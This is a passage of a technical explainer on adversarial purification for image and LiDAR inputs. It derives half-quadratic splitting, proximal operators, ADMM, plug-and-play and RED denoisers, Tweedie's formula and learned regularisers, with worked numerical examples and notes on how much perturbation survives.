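They report average robust accuracy 26.45% better than adversarial training across different norms, and 9.39% better than other purifiers across several attacks. Since the method is not trained on a particular image dataset, it can move from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet without retraining, though it has to solve a new optimisation problem for every input.

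The central limit argument, however, holds only if the perturbation's values are nearly independent from pixel to pixel. Three rounds of averaging do not weaken an attack that shifts whole 8 × 8 blocks in the same direction. Lin and colleagues also argue that their purifier is harder for existing attacks to defeat because it has no fixed parameters. But Guo and colleagues' total-variation purifier had no trained parameters either, and to attack it, Athalye and colleagues only had to run it on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass.

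## Variable splitting: separating data consistency from denoising

With the squared distance as its data term, a model-based purifier minimises $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+\lambda R(x)$. Each term is manageable alone, because the first is smallest at $x=y$ and many regularisers have known denoising methods. *Variable splitting* therefore gives each term its own copy of the unknown input and then works towards making the copies agree. *Fast Image Recovery Using Variable Splitting and Constrained Optimization* (Afonso, Bioucas-Dias and Figueiredo, 2009) traces the idea back at least to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s. DU-AP uses a form called *half-quadratic splitting* (HQS), which alternates between a step that keeps the estimate near the received input and a step that denoises it.

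### Deriving the two steps

Start by introducing a second variable $z$, the auxiliary copy, and let the regulariser act on it:

$$\min_{x,z}\;\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+\lambda R(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z=x .$$

This is still the original problem, because the constraint forces the copies to be equal. HQS replaces the constraint with a quadratic penalty, whose weight $b$ sets how strongly the copies attract each other:

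$$J(x,z)=\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+\lambda R(z)+\tfrac b2\|z-x\|_2^2 .$$

The algorithm now minimises $J$ over $x$ with $z$ fixed, then over $z$ with $x$ fixed, and repeats.

In the $x$-step, the regulariser is a constant, and setting the derivative of the other two terms to zero gives $(x-y)+b(x-z)=0$, so

$$x=\frac{y+bz}{1+b}.$$

This is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of the received input $y$ and the auxiliary copy $z$. With $b=1$ it is their midpoint, and with $b=9$ it takes a tenth from $y$ and nine tenths from $z$.

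In the $z$-step, the data term is constant. Dividing what remains by $b$ leaves the problem of minimising $\tfrac{\lambda}{b}R(z)+\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2$. The solution is a *proximal operator*, the map that sends a point $v$ to the minimiser of a function $h$ plus half the squared distance to $v$:

$$\operatorname{prox}_h(v)=\arg\min_u\;h(u)+\tfrac12\|u-v\|_2^2 ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\operatorname{prox}_{(\lambda/b)R}(x).$$

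This step is an ordinary denoising problem with $x$ as the noisy image, and it does not involve the received input $y$. If $R$ is the negative log of the prior, the step assumes Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda/b$. A designer can therefore later replace the step with a trained denoiser.

Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, describe $\operatorname{prox}_h(v)$ as a compromise between making $h$ small and staying near $v$. A point that already minimises $h$ does not move. If $h$ is zero inside an allowed region and infinite outside it, the operator returns the nearest allowed point. If $h$ is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), the operator never moves two points further apart. Parikh and Boyd divide the squared distance by the weight, while *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) multiplies the squared distance by it, as this section does with $b$.

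The $x$-step is also a proximal operator, for the data term. In *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser*, Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues (2025) therefore write each HQS iteration as the composition of two proximal operators.

*Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play* (Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis, 2021) credits HQS to a 1995 paper by Geman and Yang, though its history goes back slightly further. *Analysis of Half-Quadratic Minimization Methods for Signal and Image Recovery* names Geman and Reynolds (1992) as the pioneers of a multiplicative version, in which the auxiliary variable weights the squared differences in the image, and Geman and Yang as the pioneers of the additive version, in which it is subtracted, as in $\|z-x\|_2^2$. Both were meant to speed up restoration methods that preserve edges. The method is called half-quadratic because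 $J$ is quadratic in $x$ when $z$ is fixed, however complicated $R$ may be. Geman and Yang chose the penalty on their auxiliary variable so that minimising over it gave back the original cost exactly. The modern form with an adjustable $b$ solves a slightly different problem unless $b$ is very large.

### Two pixels worked by hand

This example uses a two-pixel input, $y=(1,\,0.3)$, with $R(x)=|x_1|+|x_2|$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $b=1$. The proximal operator of this $R$ is the sparsity regulariser's shrinking rule, with threshold $\lambda/b=0.2$. Starting from $z=y$, the rounds go as follows.

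| Round | $x$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0) |
| 3 | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.65, 0) |
| 4 | (0.825, 0.15) | (0.625, 0) |
| 5 | (0.8125, 0.15) | (0.6125, 0) |
| Limit | (0.8, 0.15) | (0.6, 0) |

Applying the shrinking rule once to $y$ with threshold $\lambda$ gives the exact MAP estimate, $(0.8,\,0.1)$. In the limit, $x$ matches this estimate in the first pixel but is too large in the second, while $z$ is too small in both.

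The first $z$ exactly minimises the original objective, because starting from $z=y$ makes the first $x$-step do nothing, and with $b=1$ the denoising threshold $\lambda/b$ equals $\lambda$. Every later round moves away from this answer and closer to the minimiser of $J$, which is some way from the minimiser of the original objective when $b$ is small.

A larger $b$ closes the gap. These are the limits for the same input:

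| $b$ | $x$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.15) | (0.6, 0) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0) |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.78, 0.08) |
| 100 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.798, 0.098) |

In this example $x$ is exact from $b=2$ onwards, and from there each entry of $z$ is too small by $0.2/b$.

Convergence is slower when $b$ is large. As long as a pixel stays above the threshold, each round multiplies its distance from the limit by $b/(1+b)$, which is a half for $b=1$ but about 99% for $b=100$. After five rounds with $b=100$, $z$ is still $(0.990,\,0.290)$, so the purifier has barely changed the input. Afonso and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to start with a small penalty weight and raise it slowly. They also warn that the joint problem in both variables becomes ill-conditioned, or numerically delicate, as the weight grows. With an identity operator, each step is simple arithmetic, so the ill-conditioning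 appears as slow convergence.

The designer must also choose which copy to return, and this matters a lot when $b$ is small. The $x$-step always mixes in a share $1/(1+b)$ of the received input, perturbation included, so ending on it restores some of what the denoiser has just removed. Hurault and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in deblurring and similar tasks. After their algorithm converged, they applied one more denoising step to remove the residual noise introduced by the last data step. In purification, that residue contains part of the attacker's perturbation. But $z$ is more heavily denoised and loses more genuine detail. In the example with $b=1$, returning $z$ deletes the second pixel entirely, while the exact MAP estimate keeps a third of it.

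### One proximal step gives the same answer

The limit $z=(0.6,\,0)$ is what the shrinking rule gives when applied to $y$ with a threshold of 0.4, twice the intended $\lambda$. The same holds for every regulariser, by a short argument. (This derivation is original here, as is the one for the surviving perturbation below.)

For any fixed $z$, the best $x$ is $(y+bz)/(1+b)$. The two differences in $J$ are then

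$$y-x=\frac{b}{1+b}(y-z),\qquad z-x=\frac{1}{1+b}(z-y).$$

Substituting them into the two quadratic terms gives

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{b^2}{(1+b)^2}\|y-z\|_2^2+\frac b2\cdot\frac{1}{(1+b)^2}\|y-z\|_2^2=\frac{b}{2(1+b)}\|y-z\|_2^2 .$$

So $x$ has disappeared, and $z$ minimises $\lambda R(z)+\tfrac{b}{2(1+b)}\|z-y\|_2^2$. Multiplying by $(1+b)/b$ puts this in the form of a proximal operator:

$$z=\operatorname{prox}_{\lambda\frac{1+b}{b}R}(y).$$

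The joint minimum of $J$ is therefore one proximal step from the received input, with the prior weight raised from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1+b)/b$. With $b=1$ the weight doubles, and with $b=100$ it rises by 1%. Designers already tune $\lambda$, so they could get the same $z$ by choosing a larger $\lambda$ and denoising once. Splitting adds no modelling power when the operator is the identity, the data term is squared and the prior is exact.

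Eliminating $z$ instead explains the other copy. The pair of terms containing $z$ becomes a function of $x$ alone:

$$M(x)=\min_z\;\lambda R(z)+\tfrac b2\|z-x\|_2^2 .$$

This is the *Moreau envelope*, which Parikh and Boyd describe as a smoothed form of the original function with the same minimisers. The returned $x$ therefore minimises the usual data term plus a smoothed regulariser. For the absolute value, the smoothing replaces the sharp corner at zero with a parabola that extends $\lambda/b$ to either side. With $b=1$ the second pixel ends up at 0.15, inside the rounded part, where the pull towards zero is weaker than it should be. The gradient formula in *A quasi-Newton proximal splitting method* (2012) gives this pull as $b(x-z)$. At the limit it must balance $y-x$, and for the second pixel both are 0.15.

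The elimination only requires that the minimisers exist. If $R$ is also convex, the alternation reaches the joint minimum, because the proximal operator never increases the distance between two candidates and the averaging step multiplies it by $b/(1+b)$. Every starting point therefore leads to the same limit.

Without convexity, the alternation can get stuck above the minimum of $J$. Suppose $R$ counts the nonzero pixels, with $\lambda=0.2$ and $b=1$ as before, and the input is a single pixel of value 0.8. The proximal operator is now a hard threshold, which keeps values above $\sqrt{2\lambda/b}\approx0.63$ and sets smaller ones to zero. Starting from $z=0.8$, neither step changes anything, and $J$ stays at 0.2, even though $z=0$ with $x=0.4$ gives $J=0.16$. So a purifier with a non-convex regulariser may return something different from the single proximal step, and the result then depends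 on the starting point as well as the objective.

### Proximal gradient descent and ADMM

Two other algorithms use the same ingredients. *Proximal gradient descent* takes a gradient step on the data term and then applies the regulariser's proximal operator. With step size $s$, a round is

$$z\leftarrow\operatorname{prox}_{s\lambda R}\big(z-s(z-y)\big).$$

For purification, a step size of $s=1$ finishes in one iteration, because the gradient step lands exactly on $y$ and the proximal step then returns the MAP estimate. In deblurring, usually no step size undoes the blur in a single step, so the method needs many iterations. Afonso and colleagues note that it can be very slow when $\lambda$ is small or the forward operator is ill-conditioned.

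Substituting the HQS average into the denoising step gives $z\leftarrow\operatorname{prox}_{(\lambda/b)R}\big(z-\tfrac{1}{1+b}(z-y)\big)$. This is proximal gradient descent with step size $1/(1+b)$ and the prior weight $\lambda(1+b)/b$ from the elimination. For this data term, HQS and proximal gradient descent are the same algorithm with different settings.

The *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM) removes the error that HQS leaves at a finite $b$. It keeps a third array $u$, a running correction that accumulates the disagreement between the copies:

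$$x\leftarrow\frac{y+b(z-u)}{1+b},\qquad z\leftarrow\operatorname{prox}_{(\lambda/b)R}(x+u),\qquad u\leftarrow u+x-z .$$

The correction stops changing only when $x=z$, so a converged run satisfies the original constraint for any value of $b$. In the two-pixel example with $b=1$, starting from $z=y$ and $u=0$, the first round gives $x=(1,\,0.3)$, $z=(0.8,\,0.1)$ and $u=(0.2,\,0.2)$. The second round gives the exact answer, $x=z=(0.8,\,0.1)$, and later rounds don't change it. The split Bregman method in Guo and colleagues' total-variation purifier belongs to the same family.

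Afonso and colleagues found that their ADMM-based solver was consistently faster than three leading gradient-based methods at removing blur, filling in missing pixels and reconstructing images from some of their frequencies. They attribute the speed to the solver's use of the data term's curvature, since the competing methods essentially use only its gradient. That advantage depends on the forward operator. In purification the operator is the identity, which has the same curvature in every direction, so using the curvature gives no advantage.

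### What splitting can add

If one denoising step gives the same answer, a designer needs another reason to alternate. One reason is an extra hand-written term. DU-AP's objective contains a penalty $\mu\|\nabla_h x\|_2^2$ on differences between horizontal neighbours, on top of its learned regulariser. The designer could merge the two into a single regulariser, but would then have to find the proximal operator of the sum, which rarely has a simple form. With splitting, the penalty goes into the $x$-step, which stays quadratic:

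$$\big((1+b)I+2\mu\nabla_h^{\top}\nabla_h\big)x=y+bz .$$

If the rows wrap around, as they do in a full LiDAR rotation, a Fourier transform along each row solves this exactly. This step divides the component at frequency $\omega$ by $1+b+8\mu\sin^2(\omega/2)$. With $b=1$ and $\mu=0.25$, a constant row is divided by 2, as in the plain average, and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is divided by 4. So the step smooths the rows somewhat before the denoiser runs.

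Some extra terms don't need splitting. For example, a designer might add $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x-a\|_2^2$ to keep the estimate near a fixed image $a$, such as a prediction from the previous scan. Parikh and Boyd give a rule for absorbing such a term into one proximal step, which in this case is $\operatorname{prox}_{\frac{\lambda}{1+\rho}R}$ applied to the weighted average $(y+\rho a)/(1+\rho)$.

Splitting is more useful when the data term isn't quadratic. Only the $x$-step changes. For the absolute distance $\|y-x\|_1$, each pixel moves from $z$ towards $y$ by at most $1/b$, stopping if it reaches $y$ sooner. For a hard limit, the $x$-step projects $z$ back inside the budget around $y$, as PGD does with its perturbation. Suppose the denoiser proposes 20.00 m for the LiDAR pixel with the spurious reading of 25.00 m. With $b=10$, the squared distance gives 20.45 m, the absolute distance 20.10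 m, and a hard limit of 0.2 m gives 24.80 m. The hard limit is also a reason to return $x$ rather than $z$, since $z$ may lie outside the budget.

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Variational Image Reconstruction with Learned Convex Regularizers* (Wong, Ehrhardt and Mukherjee, 2024) pairs an absolute-distance data term with a convex neural regulariser to remove salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Because the proximal operator of a whole network is often impractical to compute, the method splits the problem further, with a separate auxiliary variable for each layer's output, so that each step handles only one layer. *Plug and Play Splitting Techniques for Poisson Image Restoration* (2025) uses ADMM in a similar way for Poisson noise, the random variation in photon counts, and again only the data step has to reflect the kind of noise.

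The usual reason to split is that the forward operator isn't the identity. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct MRI scans using a fixed number of rounds of quadratic-penalty splitting. In a simplified scanner with one receiver coil, the $x$-step averages $y$ and $z$ at the frequencies the scanner measured and copies $z$ at the ones it skipped. The denoiser can then carry information from the measured frequencies to the skipped ones in each round, which a single denoising pass may not do well.

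Saberi and colleagues' results also show a limit of the data step as a defence. A small perturbation of the measurements causes major changes at the skipped frequencies, where no measurement constrains the estimate, while the reconstruction stays consistent with the measurements. Their theorem supports this, bounding the error at the measured frequencies by a constant multiple of the perturbation's norm. A purifier with an identity operator skips no pixels, but its data step keeps the estimate close to pixel values that the attacker has altered, so consistency with the data is weak evidence of safety there too.

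The elimination also relied on an exact proximal operator with an adjustable weight, but a trained denoiser may have only one strength. Herfeld and colleagues, for example, can compute $\operatorname{prox}_\phi$ for their learned function $\phi$ but not for multiples of it. Setting $\phi=(\lambda/b)R$ in the elimination result shows that HQS with such a denoiser converges to $z=\operatorname{prox}_{(1+b)\phi}(y)$. Alternating with $b=1$ therefore doubles the regulariser's effective strength without retraining. If the denoiser isn't the proximal operator of any function, the alternation has no equivalent single proximal step and defines a purifier of its own.

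When the regulariser is only approximate, running the solver to convergence doesn't necessarily give the best image. Wong and colleagues tested their algorithm on photographs with 30% of the pixels missing and some added noise. It needed 85.5 iterations on average to bring the objective within a relative error of 0.001, compared with 151.6 and 266.6 for two simpler methods. But the images that minimised the objective were not the closest to the originals. Wong and colleagues suggest this may be due to how they trained the regulariser.

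This gives some support to purifiers that run a few rounds and learn the settings. Each of the $K$ stages can have its own $b$, denoising strength or even denoiser, all trained to work well after exactly $K$ stages. The result generally doesn't minimise any one objective, so the elimination no longer applies. HQS then mainly provides a layout for the network, in which every stage receives $y$ again. Experiments are needed to show whether that layout is better than an ordinary network of the same size.

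### How much of the perturbation survives

Because the $x$-step repeatedly pulls the estimate back toward the received input, it always restores some of the perturbation. A simple model shows how much. Suppose the denoiser $D$ leaves the clean input unchanged and passes a fraction $j$ of the perturbation $\delta$, so that $D(x_{\text{clean}}+p\,\delta)=x_{\text{clean}}+jp\,\delta$ for any multiple $p$. This is an approximation for small perturbations, and it assumes that the denoiser doesn't change the direction of $\delta$.

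Write the converged copies as $x=x_{\text{clean}}+p\,\delta$ and $z=x_{\text{clean}}+q\,\delta$. The denoising step gives $q=jp$, and the averaging step gives $p=(1+bq)/(1+b)$. Solving the two equations gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+b(1-j)},\qquad q=\frac{j}{1+b(1-j)} .$$

With $j=0.5$ and $b=1$, $x$ keeps two thirds of the perturbation and $z$ keeps one third. A single pass of the same denoiser leaves half, so returning $z$ is better than a single pass and returning $x$ is worse. For $j$ between 0 and 1, returning $x$ beats a single pass only if $b>1/j$. Even a perfect denoiser, with $j=0$, leaves $1/(1+b)$ of the perturbation in $x$, which is half when $b=1$.

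A very large $b$ would remove everything from $x$ if the denoiser kept the same strength as $b$ changed. In ordinary HQS, the denoiser gets weaker as $b$ grows because its weight is $\lambda/b$. For the quadratic regulariser $R(z)=\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2$, for example, $j=b/(b+\lambda)$, and as $b$ grows the fraction of the perturbation left in both copies approaches $1/(1+\lambda)$, the same fraction that the exact MAP estimate keeps. Raising $b$ therefore strengthens the prior when the trained denoiser is fixed, but only makes the solution more accurate when the denoiser is an exact proximal operator.

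Real detail in the same direction as the perturbation shrinks by the same factor. If a thin pole stands 0.3 m in front of a wall and the denoiser halves that offset, then with $b=1$ the pole is 0.1 m in front of the wall in the returned $z$ and 0.2 m in front in the returned $x$. No choice of $b$ can separate the pole from an attack of the same shape, so the denoiser has to use the surrounding pixels to preserve more of the pole than of the attack.

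The data step protects detail from repeated denoising, but it protects the perturbation equally. Five passes of a denoiser with $j=0.5$ and no return to $y$ would leave about 3% of the pole's offset. With the data step, $z$ still has 33.4% after five rounds, which is practically its limit.

If $j$ exceeds 1, the denoiser enlarges the perturbation, and alternating between the two steps can enlarge it further. With $j=1.5$ and $b=1$, the perturbation converges to twice its original size in $x$ and three times in $z$. After five rounds starting from $z=y$, it has reached 1.68 and 2.53 times its original size. The alternation converges only if $j<1+1/b$. Otherwise, the perturbation grows each round until the approximation breaks down. The limit on $j$ is 2 when $b=1$ but only 1.1 when $b=10$, because a larger penalty weight reduces the received input's influence on $x$.

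A convex regulariser with an exact proximal operator rules this out, at least in the $\ell_2$ norm. If two inputs differ by $\delta$, the $\ell_2$ distance between their purified versions is at most $\|\delta\|_2$. The largest change to a single pixel can still grow. For example, if a regulariser allows only multiples of the pattern $(2,1,1,1,1)$, a perturbation that adds $\epsilon$ to all five pixels becomes $(1.5,\,0.75,\,0.75,\,0.75,\,0.75)\,\epsilon$, which is smaller in the $\ell_2$ norm but 50% larger in the first pixel.

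Non-convex regularisers offer no such protection. The hard threshold from the earlier example sends 0.62 to 0 and 0.64 to 0.64, so changing its input by 0.02 changes its output by 0.64, which is $j=32$. Hurault and colleagues say that deep denoisers aren't generally nonexpansive either, so unlike convex proximal operators, they may move two inputs further apart. Herfeld and colleagues describe trained denoisers that are exact proximal operators of non-convex functions, and their conditions allow any $j$ between 0 and 2. According to *Provably Convergent Plug-and-Play Quasi-Newton Methods* (2023), DPIR, an image-restoration method that runs HQS with a trained denoiser, can diverge when run for more iterations.

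A single fraction $j$ is also too simple for many networks, because the perturbation may come out of the denoiser pointing in another direction. Let the matrix $G$ be the denoiser's derivative at the clean input. The perturbation left in $x$ is then $\big((1+b)I-bG\big)^{-1}\delta$. Hurault and colleagues note that existing deep denoisers lack symmetric derivatives, and without symmetry a perturbation can grow even if every eigenvalue of $G$ is below 1. With

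$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=1,\qquad \delta=(0,1),$$

both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the perturbation in $x$ has length 1.11 and the one in $z$ has length 1.81. An attacker who knows the purifier can search for such directions. One attempt to make them less harmful is SMUG, an MRI method that averages the denoiser's output over several noisy copies of its input at every stage. In the knee and brain scans that Saberi and colleagues show, it failed to eliminate the attack.

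## Learned regularisers: a trained denoiser in place of a formula

The regulariser $R$ enters half-quadratic splitting only in the $z$-step, which is an ordinary denoising problem. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a formula for $R$ if it has some other way to denoise. *Plug-and-play* methods insert an existing denoiser $D$, so that each round becomes

$$x=\frac{y+bz}{1+b},\qquad z=D(x).$$

Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg introduced plug-and-play in 2013. They used ADMM as the solver and replaced its proximal step with a denoiser such as BM3D, which groups similar patches of an image and filters each group together (Reehorst and Schniter, 2018, *Regularization by Denoising*). A neural network can also serve as the denoiser. To match the $z$-step, it should remove noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda/b}$. Some networks take the noise level as an extra input, so a designer can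 change $\lambda$ or $b$ without retraining.

*Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (Tan, Mukherjee and Tang, 2025) points out that one denoiser works with many forward operators, so the same network can help deblur photographs and reconstruct scans. This flexibility matters less in purification, where the operator is nearly always the identity. Purification benefits more from the better prior a network provides, because it can learn textures and shapes that total variation would flatten.

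The drawback is that most good denoisers don't solve any stated minimisation problem. Neither BM3D nor an ordinary network is defined by a regulariser $R$, so it isn't clear whether a plug-and-play purifier minimises anything.

### Regularisation by denoising

Romano, Elad and Milanfar tried to recover an objective in *The Little Engine that Could* (2016). Their method, *regularisation by denoising* (RED), builds a penalty from a denoiser:

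$$R_{\text{RED}}(x)=\tfrac12\,x^{\top}\big(x-D(x)\big).$$

The penalty is small when the denoiser barely changes $x$, or when what it removes is uncorrelated with $x$. They argued that under mild conditions the gradient of this penalty is the denoising residual, $x-D(x)$. An optimiser could then run the denoiser once per step without differentiating it.

Plug-and-play needs a function with the same gradient. When the rounds settle, $z=D(x)$ and the averaging step gives

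$$(x-y)+b\,\big(x-D(x)\big)=0 .$$

If some function $R_D$ has gradient $x-D(x)$, this is the condition for a stationary point of $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+b\,R_D(x)$, so the purifier does have an objective. RED's fixed-point algorithm consists of the same two steps.

Reehorst and Schniter worked out the true gradient of the RED penalty. With $J$ for the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at $x$, it is

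$$\nabla R_{\text{RED}}(x)=x-\tfrac12D(x)-\tfrac12J^{\top}x .$$

This equals $x-D(x)$ under two conditions. The first is *local homogeneity*, meaning that slightly scaling an image scales its denoised version by the same factor, which implies $Jx=D(x)$. The second is that $J$ is symmetric, so a small change to pixel 5 affects the output at pixel 9 as much as the same change to pixel 9 affects the output at pixel 5.

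A denoiser that fails the first condition can still have a regulariser, but RED's formula may not give the right one. For a single positive pixel $x$ above the threshold $\tau$, the shrinking rule $D(x)=x-\tau$ leaves a residual of $\tau$. The RED penalty is $\tfrac12\tau x$, so its slope is $\tau/2$, half the residual. The Moreau envelope of $\tau|x|$ does have the residual as its gradient.

Failing the second condition is more serious, because a denoiser with an asymmetric Jacobian has no regulariser $R_D$ with gradient $x-D(x)$. If it had one, the Jacobian of $x-D(x)$ would be the matrix of second derivatives of $R_D$, which is symmetric whenever those derivatives are continuous. Conversely, a smooth denoiser whose Jacobian is symmetric everywhere does have such a regulariser.

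Reehorst and Schniter measured both failures on 17 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In the table, asymmetry is the squared size of $J-J^{\top}$ divided by that of $J$. The gradient error is the squared error from using $x-D(x)$ as the gradient of the RED penalty, divided by the squared size of the true gradient.

| Denoiser | Asymmetry | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet shrinking | 0.000 | 0.381 |
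| Median filter | 1.50 | 0.904 |
| Non-local means | 0.250 | 0.829 |
| BM3D | 1.22 | 0.790 |
| TNRD (network) | 0.038 | 0.416 |
| DnCNN (network) | 0.017 | 1.76 |

The two networks are much closer to symmetric than BM3D, yet DnCNN has the largest gradient error. Reehorst and Schniter attribute much of this error to small departures from homogeneity. Because $x$ and $D(x)$ are nearly equal, an error that is small compared with the image can be large compared with the residual $x - D(x)$.

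They also ran RED on a denoising problem, where the forward operator is the identity, as in purification. With a median filter as the denoiser, the algorithm converged to a point that satisfied the fixed-point equation, but the RED objective didn't decrease along the way. *Plug-and-Play Methods for Integrating Physical and Learned Models in Computational Imaging* (2022) likewise treats RED as a search for a fixed point for practical denoisers.

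A purifier without an objective may still clean inputs well. *PnP-ReG* (2022) trains a network alongside a denoiser to supply the regulariser's gradient. It does not guarantee that a regulariser with that gradient exists, but notes that this need not make gradient descent perform worse. Without an objective, however, the designer cannot call the result a MAP estimate or monitor a run by checking that the objective decreases.

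### Tweedie's formula

The ideal Gaussian denoiser does have a regulariser, and *Tweedie's formula* shows what it is. Let $v=x+\sigma w$ be a clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, written $v$ to keep it apart from the received input $y$. The density of noisy images is the density of clean ones blurred by the noise:

$$p_\sigma(v)=\int p(x)\,g_\sigma(v-x)\,dx,\qquad g_\sigma(e)\propto e^{-\|e\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

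Differentiating the Gaussian brings down a factor of $-(v-x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(v)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\int x\,p(x)\,g_\sigma(v-x)\,dx-v\,p_\sigma(v)\right].$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(v)$ turns the left side into the gradient of $\log p_\sigma$, known as the *score*. By Bayes' rule, it turns the integral into $\mathbb E[x\mid v]$, the average of all clean images that could have produced $v$, weighted by their probability. That average is also the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error, so

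$$D(v)=v+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(v).$$

Consider again the LiDAR pixel in front of a wall, with a Gaussian prior centred on 20.0 m with standard deviation 0.1 m, and noise of standard deviation 0.2 m. The blurred density has variance $0.01+0.04=0.05$. At a reading of 20.30 m, the score is $-0.30/0.05=-6$, and the denoiser returns $20.30-0.04\times6=20.06$ m, the same value as the squared-distance MAP estimate. (The two agree because everything here is Gaussian.)

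So a network trained only to remove Gaussian noise also learns a prior. Its residual $v-D(v)$ approximates the gradient of $-\sigma^2\log p_\sigma(v)$, which is the missing $R_D$. Substituting this into the fixed-point equation also explains the penalty weight $b$. If the designer assumes a Gaussian perturbation of variance $s^2$, the stationary points of the negative log-posterior under the blurred prior satisfy the equation with $b=s^2/\sigma^2$. Setting $b=1$ assumes that the perturbation has the same variance as the noise the denoiser removes.

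The usual training loss is the mean squared error $\mathbb E\|D(x+\sigma w)-x\|_2^2$. It equals the ideal denoiser's error, which no training can reduce, plus $\sigma^4$ times the average squared error in the score. Hoang and colleagues train the score network in their purifier with a rescaled version of this loss.

Reehorst and Schniter describe the prior when the only knowledge of clean images is a training set. The blurred density is then a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training image, and the ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images, with those nearest the input counting most. A real network can't represent that average exactly, so it learns a smoother approximation, which also works on images outside the training set.

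The formula describes the blurred density, not the clean one, and the average it returns may be implausible. Suppose a LiDAR pixel belongs either to a pole at 19.7 m or to the wall at 20.0 m, with equal probability. At a reading of 19.85 m, the ideal denoiser returns 19.85 m, where there is no surface. If $\sigma=0.1$ m, it moves a reading of 19.90 m towards the wall, to 19.95 m. If $\sigma=0.2$ m, it returns 19.88 m for the same reading, because the two surfaces are harder to tell apart under stronger noise. A denoiser trained for strong noise can therefore blend alternatives that one trained for weaker noise would keep separate.

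### Training an explicit regulariser

Plug-and-play learns $R$ implicitly, and a trained $D$ only approximates the ideal denoiser, so its Jacobian needn't be symmetric. The alternative is to train a network that outputs a single number $R(x)$ for each image, which guarantees that the regulariser's gradient is the gradient of an actual function.

*Adversarial regularisers* learn this number by comparing clean images with degraded ones. (The name refers to a style of training, not to attacks on a classifier.) The loss is the average $R$ over the clean set minus the average over the degraded set, plus a penalty on steep gradients, so training pushes $R$ down on clean images and up on degraded ones. The two sets need not show the same scenes, so training doesn't require matched pairs. Wong and colleagues trained such a regulariser on 1,000 greyscale photographs, using copies with salt-and-pepper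 noise as the degraded set. A purifier could use attacked inputs instead, but $R$ would then learn to recognise those particular attacks. The loss only ensures that $R$ separates the two sets on average, and doesn't make $R$ a log density.

The network Wong and colleagues use is also convex in its input. Each layer computes

$$a_{i+1}=h_i\big(V_ix+W_ia_i+c_i\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the previous layer's output, the weights $W_i$ are non-negative and the activation functions $h_i$ are convex and non-decreasing. Such a combination of convex functions is again convex. With the squared-distance data term, the objective has a single minimum, and a suitable solver reaches it from any starting point.

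Convexity also restricts what the regulariser can express. If $R$ is convex, the penalty on the average of two images is never higher than the larger of their two penalties. So if the pole at 19.7 m and the wall at 20.0 m both have a low penalty, 19.85 m must have one too. Likewise, if a photograph of a cat and one of a dog both have a low penalty, so must the two superimposed.

*Gradient-step denoisers*, which Hurault and colleagues use in their plug-and-play work, avoid this restriction and keep an explicit function. They define the denoiser as one gradient step on a function $g$, which they build from an ordinary image-to-image network $N$:

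$$D(x)=x-\nabla g(x),\qquad g(x)=\tfrac12\|x-N(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The denoiser is $D(x)=N(x)+J_N^{\top}\big(x-N(x)\big)$, where $J_N$ is the Jacobian of $N$. The second term makes the Jacobian of $D$ symmetric. Training uses the ordinary squared error on images with Gaussian noise. According to *Convergent plug-and-play with proximal denoiser and unconstrained regularization parameter* (2023), the constraint doesn't prevent state-of-the-art denoising.

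In a purifier, these denoisers give a simple guarantee. Substituting $D=x-\nabla g$ into the plug-and-play round gives

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{1}{1+b}\Big[(x-y)+b\,\nabla g(x)\Big],$$

which is gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2+b\,g(x)$ with step size $1/(1+b)$. If $\nabla g$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two inputs, every round lowers this objective until the gradient vanishes, provided $L<2+1/b$. The objective may have several dips, so the guarantee doesn't say which one the purifier reaches.

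A stricter condition, $L<1$, makes $D$ an exact proximal operator of some possibly non-convex function. Tan and colleagues explain that designers usually encourage $L<1$ with a penalty during training, because building the limit into the network is difficult. The penalty doesn't guarantee the limit, so the algorithms occasionally diverge.

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas write the RED regulariser as $\tfrac12\|x-D(x)\|_2^2$, which is the gradient-step function with $D$ in place of $N$. This differs from the penalty of Romano and colleagues. Their update treats the denoised image as a constant, which omits the Jacobian term. For a single denoiser, the step then follows $D(x)-x$, the score direction in Tweedie's formula, and generally doesn't follow the gradient of the stated function.

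### Training inside the solver

*Deep unrolling* trains all $K$ stages of a solver together, as one long network. A typical loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|x^{(K)}(y)-x_{\text{clean}}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $x^{(K)}$ is the estimate after the last round. The gradient of this loss passes back through all $K$ rounds, so training needs memory for each of them.

An unrolled denoiser is trained to correct the error present at its own step in the sequence, which makes a small network more effective. This error mixes the perturbation with errors from earlier denoising steps, and is rarely Gaussian. A plug-and-play denoiser receives the same kind of mixture in its input, the average $(y+bz)/(1+b)$, but is trained on Gaussian noise.

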